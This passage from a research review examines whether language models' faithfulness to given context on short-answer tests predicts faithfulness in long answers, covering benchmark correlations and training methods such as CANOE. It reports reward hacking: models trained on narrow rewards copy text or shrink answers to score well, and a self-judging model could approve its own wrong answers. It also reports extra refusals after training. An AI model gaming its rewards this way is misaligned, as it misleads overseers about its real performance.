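| Model | ConFiQA | XSum | WikiLarge | CLAPNQ |
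|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 68.4% | 80.3% | 83.0% | 73.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 49.5% | 82.8% | 85.6% | 71.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 49.5% | 75.4% | 91.0% | 66.0% |
| OpenAI o1 | 49.0% | 81.0% | 88.1% | 68.0% |
| GPT-4o | 31.5% | 80.7% | 88.1% | 70.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking on | 27.1% | 79.0% | 81.4% | 72.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off | 26.0% | 78.3% | 81.7% | 68.3% |

DeepSeek R1 beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking turned off by 42 points on ConFiQA but by only 2 points on XSum. Claude often refused to repeat a false statement about a celebrity, but this evidently did not make it much worse at summarising news.

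A rank correlation measures how similarly two tests order the models. It is 1 if the orders are identical, −1 if they are reversed, and around 0 if they are unrelated. ConFiQA's rank correlation is 0.25 with XSum, 0.44 with WikiLarge, 0.18 with CLAPNQ, and 0.38 with the average of the three long tasks.

These correlations are positive but too uncertain to show a relationship. With seven models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant at the 5 percent level. Leaving out a single model can also change the correlation greatly. Without GPT-4o mini, the correlation between ConFiQA and XSum would be 0.66.

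ConFiQA's false passages don't fully explain the weak correlations. Si and colleagues also ran a version of the test with true passages, and its correlation with the average of the long tasks is 0.36, almost the same as with the false passages.

Scores on the long tasks do not agree well with one another either. The correlation is 0.29 between XSum and CLAPNQ, 0.09 between XSum and WikiLarge, and −0.68 between WikiLarge and CLAPNQ. A model's faithfulness may depend on the task as much as on the length of the answer. Alternatively, the rankings may mostly reflect noise. The seven XSum scores span only 7.4 points, so a few mistakes by MiniCheck could change their order, whereas the ConFiQA scores span more than 42 points. The scores are also not adjusted for length, so a model that writes longer summaries has more chances to fail.

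Si and colleagues' table also includes six smaller open-weight models without CANOE training. Adding these to the seven reduces the correlation between ConFiQA and the average of the long tasks to zero. This is partly because larger models can be worse at following false passages but better at some long tasks. The 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 scored lower than the 7-billion-parameter version on ConFiQA (43.7 versus 52.5 percent), but higher on XSum (71.2 versus 63.4 percent) and WikiLarge (90.4 versus 57.8 percent).

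This pattern has exceptions. Qwen 2.5 32B scored only 20.2 percent on XSum, and Llama 3 70B did worse than Llama 3 8B on ConFiQA and CLAPNQ.

All of these models date from early 2025 or before. The results are a reason not to assume that a good short-form score implies a good long-form one, but they provide little evidence of how closely the two scores are related in models from late 2026.

### Why closed-book scores are a poor stand-in

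A model can do well on closed-book questions and badly at grounding, or the reverse, as the earlier comparison of o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on the FACTS Leaderboard showed. The other models' results help to show whether the two scores are related. The table shows eight of the 15 models that Cheng and colleagues tested on all parts of the leaderboard in 2025. In the Search part, a model looks up information on the web and gives a short answer.

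| Model | Grounding (long answers) | Parametric (closed-book) | Search (short answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 63.2% | 63.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% | 30.7% | 60.0% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 55.8% | 77.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% | 83.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% | 30.6% | 73.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 58.3% | 16.0% | 67.9% |
| Grok 4 | 54.7% | 58.6% | 75.3% |
| o3 | 36.2% | 57.1% | 74.8% |

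Across all 15 models, the rank correlation between the closed-book and grounding scores is 0.28, with a 95 percent interval of roughly −0.3 to 0.7.

Closed-book scores also depend on how willing a model is to guess. GPT-5 mini declined to answer 67.6 percent of the questions but was right on 49.6 percent of those it attempted. Ranking the models by their accuracy on attempted questions raises the correlation with grounding only slightly, to 0.34.

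Scores on the Search part barely predict grounding scores, with a rank correlation of only 0.04, even though a model has to read retrieved text to answer most Search questions. The researchers had removed every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching, which probably lowered that model's score. Without that model, the correlation rises to 0.27. The Search score also depends on how well a model chooses its queries, and it measures whether an answer is correct, not whether the retrieved text supports it, so a model can find the wrong page, report its contents faithfully and get no credit.

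### The same facts, asked separately and together

All these comparisons use different questions for the short and long tests. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues avoided this in the closed-book study described earlier by asking for the same facts in short and long answers. They took 600 topics from Wikipedia, half from its most-viewed pages and half from its least-viewed ones, and had a language model write five factual questions about each, which people then checked. Each of the 16 models answered all 3,000 questions twice, first separately in one sentence each, then with the five questions on each topic combined into a single request.

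For example, one request about the Punic Wars asked when the first war took place, how long the wars lasted, which powers fought, who the famous Carthaginian general was, and what he took across the Alps into Italy. A judge model graded each of the five facts in the long answer, so extra claims and length did not directly affect the comparison.

Nearly every model got the same result in both formats, right or wrong, for 73 to 78 percent of the facts. This is more agreement than chance would produce. If a model got 40 percent of the facts right in one format and 35 percent in the other, and the results were unrelated, the two formats would agree on 53 percent of the facts.

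Most of this agreement came from facts that the models got wrong both times. Two wrong answers counted as consistent even if they differed. For example, a model was consistent if it dated the First Punic War (264 to 241 BCE) to "264 to 243 BCE" in one format and "264 to 241 AD" in the other. A high consistency score therefore does not indicate that a model is accurate.

Right and wrong answers also came in runs. After four correct facts in a row, the chance that the next was correct rose from a baseline of 30 percent to 57 percent. After three errors in a row, it fell from 45 to 24 percent.

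Errors could cluster because an early error leads the model into others, or because the model knows some topics better than others. If four facts are correct, the topic is probably familiar, so the fifth is more likely to be correct even if the earlier answers don't affect it. Only the first explanation would mean that answering the questions together does harm.

The researchers also switched off components in four of the smaller models, one at a time, to see which ones mattered for each answer. The components that mattered in the two formats overlapped more when a model got a fact right in both than when it got the fact right in only one. A simple classifier based on this overlap classified the two cases correctly about three-quarters of the time, compared with half for guessing.

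The test is closed-book, so it measures whether models recall facts consistently, not whether they are faithful. A version with the Wikipedia article in the prompt could measure faithfulness.

### The same documents, with different answer lengths

*Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (Levy, Shlomov and Choshen, 2026), a study of search systems, comes closer to that test. It mainly compared ways of finding and selecting documents, but it also varied GPT-5.1's answering prompt. One prompt requires a single concise sentence based only on the context, with no explanation. The other allows a longer answer but requires the model to give a citation for each claim and to say if the context is insufficient.

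They ran both prompts on the same questions with a collection of 100,000 documents. GPT-5.1 was also the judge, using Ragas to calculate the share of claims that the retrieved text supported.

| Search system | One sentence | Longer answer with citations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 61.3% | 77.4% |
| Balanced | 66.0% | 83.5% |
| Maximum reliability | 65.3% | 82.6% |

The longer answers scored 16 to 18 points higher for all three systems. Levy and colleagues attribute this to longer answers drawing more claims from the same evidence. Easy, well-supported claims can raise the average even if the main claim is no more reliable.

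However, the prompts differ in more than length. Asking for citations may make a model check its claims more carefully, and only the longer prompt includes instructions for when evidence is missing.

The result in the table also depends on the scoring rule. Suppose that each one-sentence answer from the standard system made one claim and each longer answer made five (the counts are invented). If errors were independent, 61 percent of the one-sentence answers would be fully supported, compared with 28 percent of the longer ones. The longer answers would score higher on the share of supported claims but lower on the share of fully supported answers.

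The choice of judge adds further uncertainty. When Claude Opus 4.7 rescored 220 of the study's answers, its scores correlated at only 0.44 with GPT-5.1's. Levy and colleagues therefore rely on comparisons between systems rather than exact scores. The comparison of the two prompts also used only one answering model, so it cannot show whether the models most faithful in one sentence are also the most faithful in several.

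### Short answers after long reasoning

Many models now write out their reasoning before giving a short answer. A test that scores only the final answer treats this output as short-form, but the reasoning makes many claims about the context, and some may be unsupported.

A model answering the earlier question about George Harrison's age when his first solo album came out might write that Harrison was born in Liverpool on 25 February 1943, that the album came out in November 1968, and that he was therefore 25. If the source does not mention Liverpool, the first step contains an unsupported claim, but the final answer is still faithful.

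In *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) measured how often models' reasoning departs from the context. They collected about 160,000 pieces of reasoning from ten models answering questions from four datasets. Two datasets require combining facts from several passages, and the other two contain logic questions from exams. They chose questions whose answers follow from the context, so a correct final answer should normally also be faithful.

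They count a step as faithful if the context states or logically implies every claim in it. Long-form evaluations apply the same kind of test to answers. The test does not measure whether the written reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer.

Human annotators labelled 437 pieces of reasoning, averaging 4.7 steps each. In the two datasets that require combining facts, 44.0 and 49.0 percent of steps were unfaithful, compared with 29.4 and 30.8 percent in the two logic datasets.

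The kinds of error also differed. When combining facts, models invented evidence, contradicted the passages, attached a detail to the wrong person, or wrongly reported that information was missing. On the logic questions, they more often broke a stated rule, reversed a relationship, or drew a stronger conclusion than the passage supported.

The final answer was correct in 49.5 percent of the pieces of reasoning that had at least one unfaithful step. A test of the final answer alone would pass these, but a long-form test that requires support for every claim would fail them. The difference matters if the user reads the reasoning as an explanation. For example, a legal assistant could give the right filing deadline but justify it with a clause that isn't in the contract.

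These rates probably overstate how often the problem occurs in ordinary use. To make the benchmark difficult, Pham and colleagues selected the 437 examples from cases where three judge models disagreed about the labels, so reasoning with no errors, or with only obvious ones, was less likely to be included. The results show that a correct short answer can follow unfaithful reasoning, but they don't measure how often this happens in a typical set of questions.

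## Does training on short answers make long answers more faithful?

Released models differ in size, training data and much else, so it is hard to tell by comparing them whether faithfulness in short answers carries over to long ones. A stronger test is to train one model to be more faithful in short answers and compare its long answers before and after. If the long answers also become more faithful, the training is the likely cause.

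Si and colleagues used CANOE, the training method mentioned earlier, to train models only on questions with short answers. They then tested the models on summarization and other long-form tasks that were not in the training data.

### How CANOE works

The data come from about 30,000 Wikidata triples. GPT-4o wrote passages and questions based on the triples, and the last item in the triple served as the reference answer, so nobody had to label anything. The 10,000 training questions are of four kinds:

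- 2,000 have a passage that states the answer outright.
- 2,000 require the model to combine two to four facts.
- 1,000 mix in passages written for other questions, so the model has to find the relevant one.
- 5,000 are versions of the first three kinds in which the passage supports a false answer.

The false passages make up half the data so that the model cannot succeed by recalling facts. But every passage contains an answer, so the model gets no training in abstaining.

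For each question, the model writes out its reasoning, then a long answer in full sentences, then a short answer of a few words. If the question is which country Super Mario comes from, the long answer could be "Super Mario originated from Japan" and the short one "Japan". The reply can earn three points:

1. One point if the short answer exactly matches the reference answer.
2. One point if the long answer is enough to recover the reference answer. To test this, software replaces the passage with the long answer, asks the model the question again, and checks its new short answer.
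3. One point if the reply follows the required format.

Training then uses GRPO, the form of reinforcement learning described earlier, with seven replies to each question.

The second reward is a substitute for checking the long answer directly against the passage, which would need a judge model. It penalises long answers that omit the right answer or get it wrong, but not those that add unsupported claims. "Super Mario originated from Japan and has appeared in over 200 games" would earn the point even if the number of games were not in the passage. In the notation used earlier, the reward tests roughly whether the long answer entails *s(q, a)*, whereas faithfulness requires that *C* entail every claim in the long answer.

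A long answer that copied the whole passage would also earn the point. Si and colleagues added a reward based on length to prevent this, but it made no significant difference to the results.

### What happens when only the short answer earns a reward

To see which parts of the method mattered, Si and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B in several ways:

| Training | Short-form score | Long-form faithfulness | Long-form quality |
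|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3 | 66.6 | 64.3 |
| Reward for short answers only | 60.5 | not meaningful | 23.5 |
| Full method, without false passages | 62.6 | 69.7 | 73.7 |
| Full method | 67.7 | 74.6 | 79.7 |

The short-form score averages FaithEval accuracy with exact-match scores on the other short tests. Long-form faithfulness is the average of the MiniCheck pass rates on XSum, WikiLarge and CLAPNQ. GPT-4o judged quality by rating features such as readability and coherence.

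Rewarding only short answers improved the short-form score by 24 points but ruined the long answers, because the model learned to copy a few words from the passage whatever the task. It replied "Comedy clubs" when asked to summarise an article about a struggling comedy club, and "Ballet" when asked for the type and definition of a dance. Such replies contain almost nothing for a claim checker to reject, so Si and colleagues did not report a faithfulness score for this version. An evaluator who looked only at that score could have thought the training had worked.

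Part of the short-form gain comes from a change in how the model words its answers. On FiQA, which has ConFiQA's questions with true passages, the full method raised exact match from 11.4 to 82.7 percent. But the untrained model's answers already contained the reference answer 59.3 percent of the time, and training raised this to 84.9 percent. If the average short-form score counts answers that contain the reference answer, instead of requiring an exact match, it rises by 21 points rather than 31.

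The best evidence that training on short answers makes long answers more faithful comes from a test in which Si and colleagues kept the full method's rewards but replaced its 5,000 questions about false passages with ordinary ones. Long-form faithfulness was 4.9 points lower than with the full method. Training on short questions whose passages contradict the model's prior knowledge therefore seems to have made its summaries and other long answers more faithful. Replacing the multi-fact questions or the mixed passages with simpler ones also reduced long-form faithfulness, to 71.7 and 70.2 respectively. Each figure appears to come from a single training run, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

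### Methods that train on one kind of answer

Si and colleagues compared CANOE with three other training methods. The simplest, supervised fine-tuning, trained the model to imitate the reference answers to the same 10,000 questions.

Another was Context-DPO, the training method that Bi and colleagues introduced alongside ConFiQA. For each question about a false passage, they generated a faithful response that follows the passage and a "stubborn" one that follows the real facts. Both state the relevant facts in template sentences and end with a short answer. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then makes the faithful response more likely relative to the stubborn one.

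The last was SCOPE, which also trains on preferences between responses. Si and colleagues applied it to 10,000 summarization examples from XSum rather than to short answers.

| Model and training | ConFiQA | FaithEval | XSum | WikiLarge | CLAPNQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, untrained | 49.2% | 52.0% | 64.2% | 77.1% | 58.5% |
| Imitation of short answers | 65.1% | 43.0% | 62.2% | 74.2% | 55.3% |
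| Context-DPO | 66.3% | 37.5% | 65.2% | 78.2% | 59.1% |
| SCOPE | 35.7% | 55.7% | 70.3% | 80.3% | 59.8% |
| CANOE | 73.5% | 74.6% | 74.4% | 84.4% | 64.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, untrained | 52.5% | 56.1% | 63.4% | 57.8% | 61.2% |
| Imitation of short answers | 62.8% | 50.3% | 55.2% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| Context-DPO | 64.5% | 45.7% | 60.2% | 53.4% | 62.8% |
| SCOPE | 39.3% | 52.3% | 68.3% | 72.0% | 63.2% |
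| CANOE | 67.6% | 70.5% | 72.4% | 86.1% | 65.2% |

("Untrained" means without any of these methods. ConFiQA scores are exact match, and FaithEval refers to its counterfactual questions.)

Training the models to imitate short answers raised both models' ConFiQA scores by more than 10 points but lowered all six of their long-form scores. Context-DPO raised Llama's ConFiQA score by 17 points and left its long-form scores almost unchanged. It lowered Qwen's scores by 3.2 points on XSum and 4.4 points on WikiLarge, and slightly raised its CLAPNQ score. Si and colleagues used only 1,000 of XSum's test articles, so a difference of less than about 4 points between two XSum scores could easily be due to chance.

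Context-DPO also lowered FaithEval scores, by 14.5 points for Llama and 10.4 for Qwen. FaithEval's false passages require the same behaviour as ConFiQA's, and its answers are also short, so answer length cannot explain why the training failed to carry over. The models may have learned how to answer ConFiQA's kind of question, much as Zhang and colleagues' models, trained on mismatched sources, learned which dataset required an answer. Some of the drop might also come from FaithEval's multiple-choice format. Context-DPO did carry over to edited passages from Natural Questions, where Llama's exact-match score rose from 37.8 to 54.6 percent.

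CANOE had an advantage on ConFiQA as well, because its training data use the same 41 kinds of fact, such as a person's citizenship or a company's chief executive. But it raised FaithEval scores by 22.6 points for Llama and 14.4 for Qwen, so it taught the models more than ConFiQA's format.

Training on summaries also improved the other long tasks, especially Qwen's score on WikiLarge. Its effect on short answers depended on the model. Llama's exact-match score on ConFiQA fell by 13.5 points, but the share of its answers that contained the reference answer rose from 58.2 to 64.6 percent, so its answers had probably just become wordier. For Qwen, that share fell from 61.0 to 47.9 percent, which suggests that it followed the false passages less often.

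### How much of CANOE's gain is transfer?

CANOE shows that training on short questions can be enough to improve long answers. But the model also generated long answers during training and received rewards for them, so the paper does not show that rewarding short answers alone is enough.

The models that gained more on short answers also did not gain more on long ones. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model gained 51.6 points on ConFiQA but only 7.1 on average across the three long tasks. The 7-billion-parameter version gained 15.1 and 13.8 points, and Llama was between the two on both measures. This reversed order could be a coincidence because there were only three models, and the smaller Qwen had more room to improve on WikiLarge.

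The comparison with the untrained models is not entirely fair either. Si and colleagues tested the CANOE models with the training prompt, which asks for reasoning, a long answer and a short one, and the other models with ordinary prompts for each task. Some of the improvement could come from reasoning before answering, and testing an untrained model with the CANOE prompt would show how much.

Answer length could also affect the scores, which are not adjusted for it. In a test with 50 questions, Levy and colleagues found that concise answers appeared more faithful than detailed ones, but only because they had fewer claims to check. The CANOE models at least did not shrink their answers to fragments, and in the comedy club example, the trained Llama model wrote seven sentences.

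Copying is harder to rule out. *Copying Is Not Grounding* found that sentences a model wrote itself were unsupported 2.3 to 4.4 times as often as sentences it copied from the passages. A model can therefore raise its faithfulness score by copying more, and Si and colleagues do not report how much their models copied. The higher quality scores make wholesale copying unlikely, but the models could have copied moderately more without anyone noticing.

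Other results suggest that the improvement is at least partly real. Si and colleagues report that three doctoral students compared answers from the trained and untrained Llama models on 90 long-form examples and favoured the trained model on faithfulness. CANOE also raised Llama's score on summaries of Chinese meetings, as judged by GPT-4o, from 42.2 to 65.2 percent, although its training passages were short and in English.

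### Do long answers do better on short questions?

A CANOE model gives both a long and a short answer to each question, and Si and colleagues checked whether each answer contained the reference answer. On average over eight short-form tests, 65.1 percent of Llama's short answers did, compared with 74.1 percent of its long ones. The long answers also did better for both Qwen models, by 6.9 and 4.2 points. Si and colleagues therefore recommend showing users the long answer.

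The scoring method could account for the whole difference. If the reference is "United States of America", a long answer that uses the full name passes but the short answer "USA" fails, even though both are right. Inclusion scoring also favours longer replies, as explained earlier. In the two smaller models, the gap was narrowest on FaithEval, at 3.6 and 2.7 points. This suggests that wording plays a part, because models choose from a list of options on FaithEval and so are less likely to word their answers differently from the reference.

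Some of the difference may be real. The model writes the long answer first, so it could state the right answer there and then make a mistake when shortening it. A judge that compared the meaning of both answers with the reference could measure how often this happens. The result would show only that the long answers were more often correct. They could still contain unsupported claims that the short answers were too short to include.

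### Training on the model's own judgement of support

Exact match works as a reward only when the answer is short and there is a reference answer to compare it with. A reward based on a yes-or-no question, whether the context supports the answer, could work for answers of any length. Rentschler and Roberts tested this kind of reward in January 2026, but only on short answers.

They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 1,600 questions from eight reading-comprehension datasets, with passages of up to 4,000 characters. One version was rewarded only for exact matches, while the other also earned a reward based on the model's own judgments of its output. After the model wrote its reasoning and answer, they asked it whether the context supported the answer and whether the solution used only information from the context. The higher the probability it gave to "yes", the larger the reward. They also showed the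 model the reference answer and asked whether its own answer matched.

| Training | FaithEval, counterfactual | Average of the eight datasets | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 32.8% | 33.3% |
| Exact match | 61.8% | 62.1% | 50.7% |
| Exact match and own verdicts | 70.4% | 57.0% | 24.2% |

Most of the improvement on FaithEval came from exact match alone, even though the training data were not designed to contradict the model's knowledge. The verdicts added 8.6 points, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 1 to 16 points on 300 test questions if we treat the two sets of results as independent.

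The verdicts lowered accuracy on the reading-comprehension questions, mainly because of DROP, which requires reasoning over details in the passage. One possible reason is that the model was less likely to say "yes" to numbers it had to calculate, since they do not appear in the passage. Without DROP, the averages would be 63.8 and 61.6 percent.

The question about using only information from the context covers the whole written solution, so it could penalise the unsupported additions that CANOE's second reward misses. But the same model writes and judges the answer, so it could learn to write wrong answers that it then approves, as in the mathematics experiments described earlier. A long answer would give it more opportunities to do so.

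### Training on long answers directly

Wang and colleagues trained on short and long questions together. The short questions came without a passage, so training on them developed recall and refusal rather than faithfulness. A correct answer scored 1 point, a refusal 0.1 and a wrong answer 0, so guessing scores higher on average than refusing whenever the chance of being right is above 10 percent. Even so, Qwen3-4B's wrong answers on TriviaQA fell from 65.9 to 18.8 percent, and its correct answers rose from 33.7 to 41.2 percent.

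The caution also appeared in long answers. When asked to write biographies from memory, the trained Qwen model declined about 30 percent of the requests and MiMo-7B about 20 percent. Wang and colleagues attribute these refusals to training on short questions, but the long-form reward may also have contributed, because a refusal contains no unsupported claims.

Whether the model refused to answer depended on the prompt. In another experiment, only half of the training prompts included an instruction to say "I don't know" when necessary. When the test prompts didn't include this instruction, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero.

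The training greatly improved scores on FACTS Grounding while roughly halving the number of claims per answer. Wang and colleagues tried to restore the lost detail by rewarding answers with more claims. The answers became longer, but this version was the least accurate of those they compared. Since every version combined short and long questions, the experiment cannot show how much the short ones contributed to grounding.

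Training on long answers alone can also lead to copying. *Copying Is Not Grounding* describes training Qwen3.5-9B with a reward equal to the share of sentences in its answer that the passages support. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions that need long answers, the share of copied text rose from 38.8 to 72.8 percent and the average answer shrank from 74 words to 14. The score for including the reference short answers fell from 45.5 to 27.6. CANOE's ablation had a similar result with short answers, because exact match can reward copying a name just as a support checker can reward copying a sentence.

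The paper's remedy is to reward a sentence only if the model has not copied most of it, the passages support it, and it adds information beyond the question. Across four models and five test sets, training with this reward reduced the error rate of the sentences the models wrote themselves by a median of 38 percent, and the models wrote more such sentences that were supported. In a blind check of answers from Llama 3.1 8B, people found 24.8 percent of sentences unsupported after training, compared with 33.2 percent before. However, the trained models declined to answer less often, even when the passages did not contain the answer.

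Some developers now train on both kinds of task. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one set of tasks in which the model writes long answers about a document and a judge checks every claim. Judges become less reliable as documents get longer, so the developers added a second set of tasks, generated from databases, whose answers software can verify.
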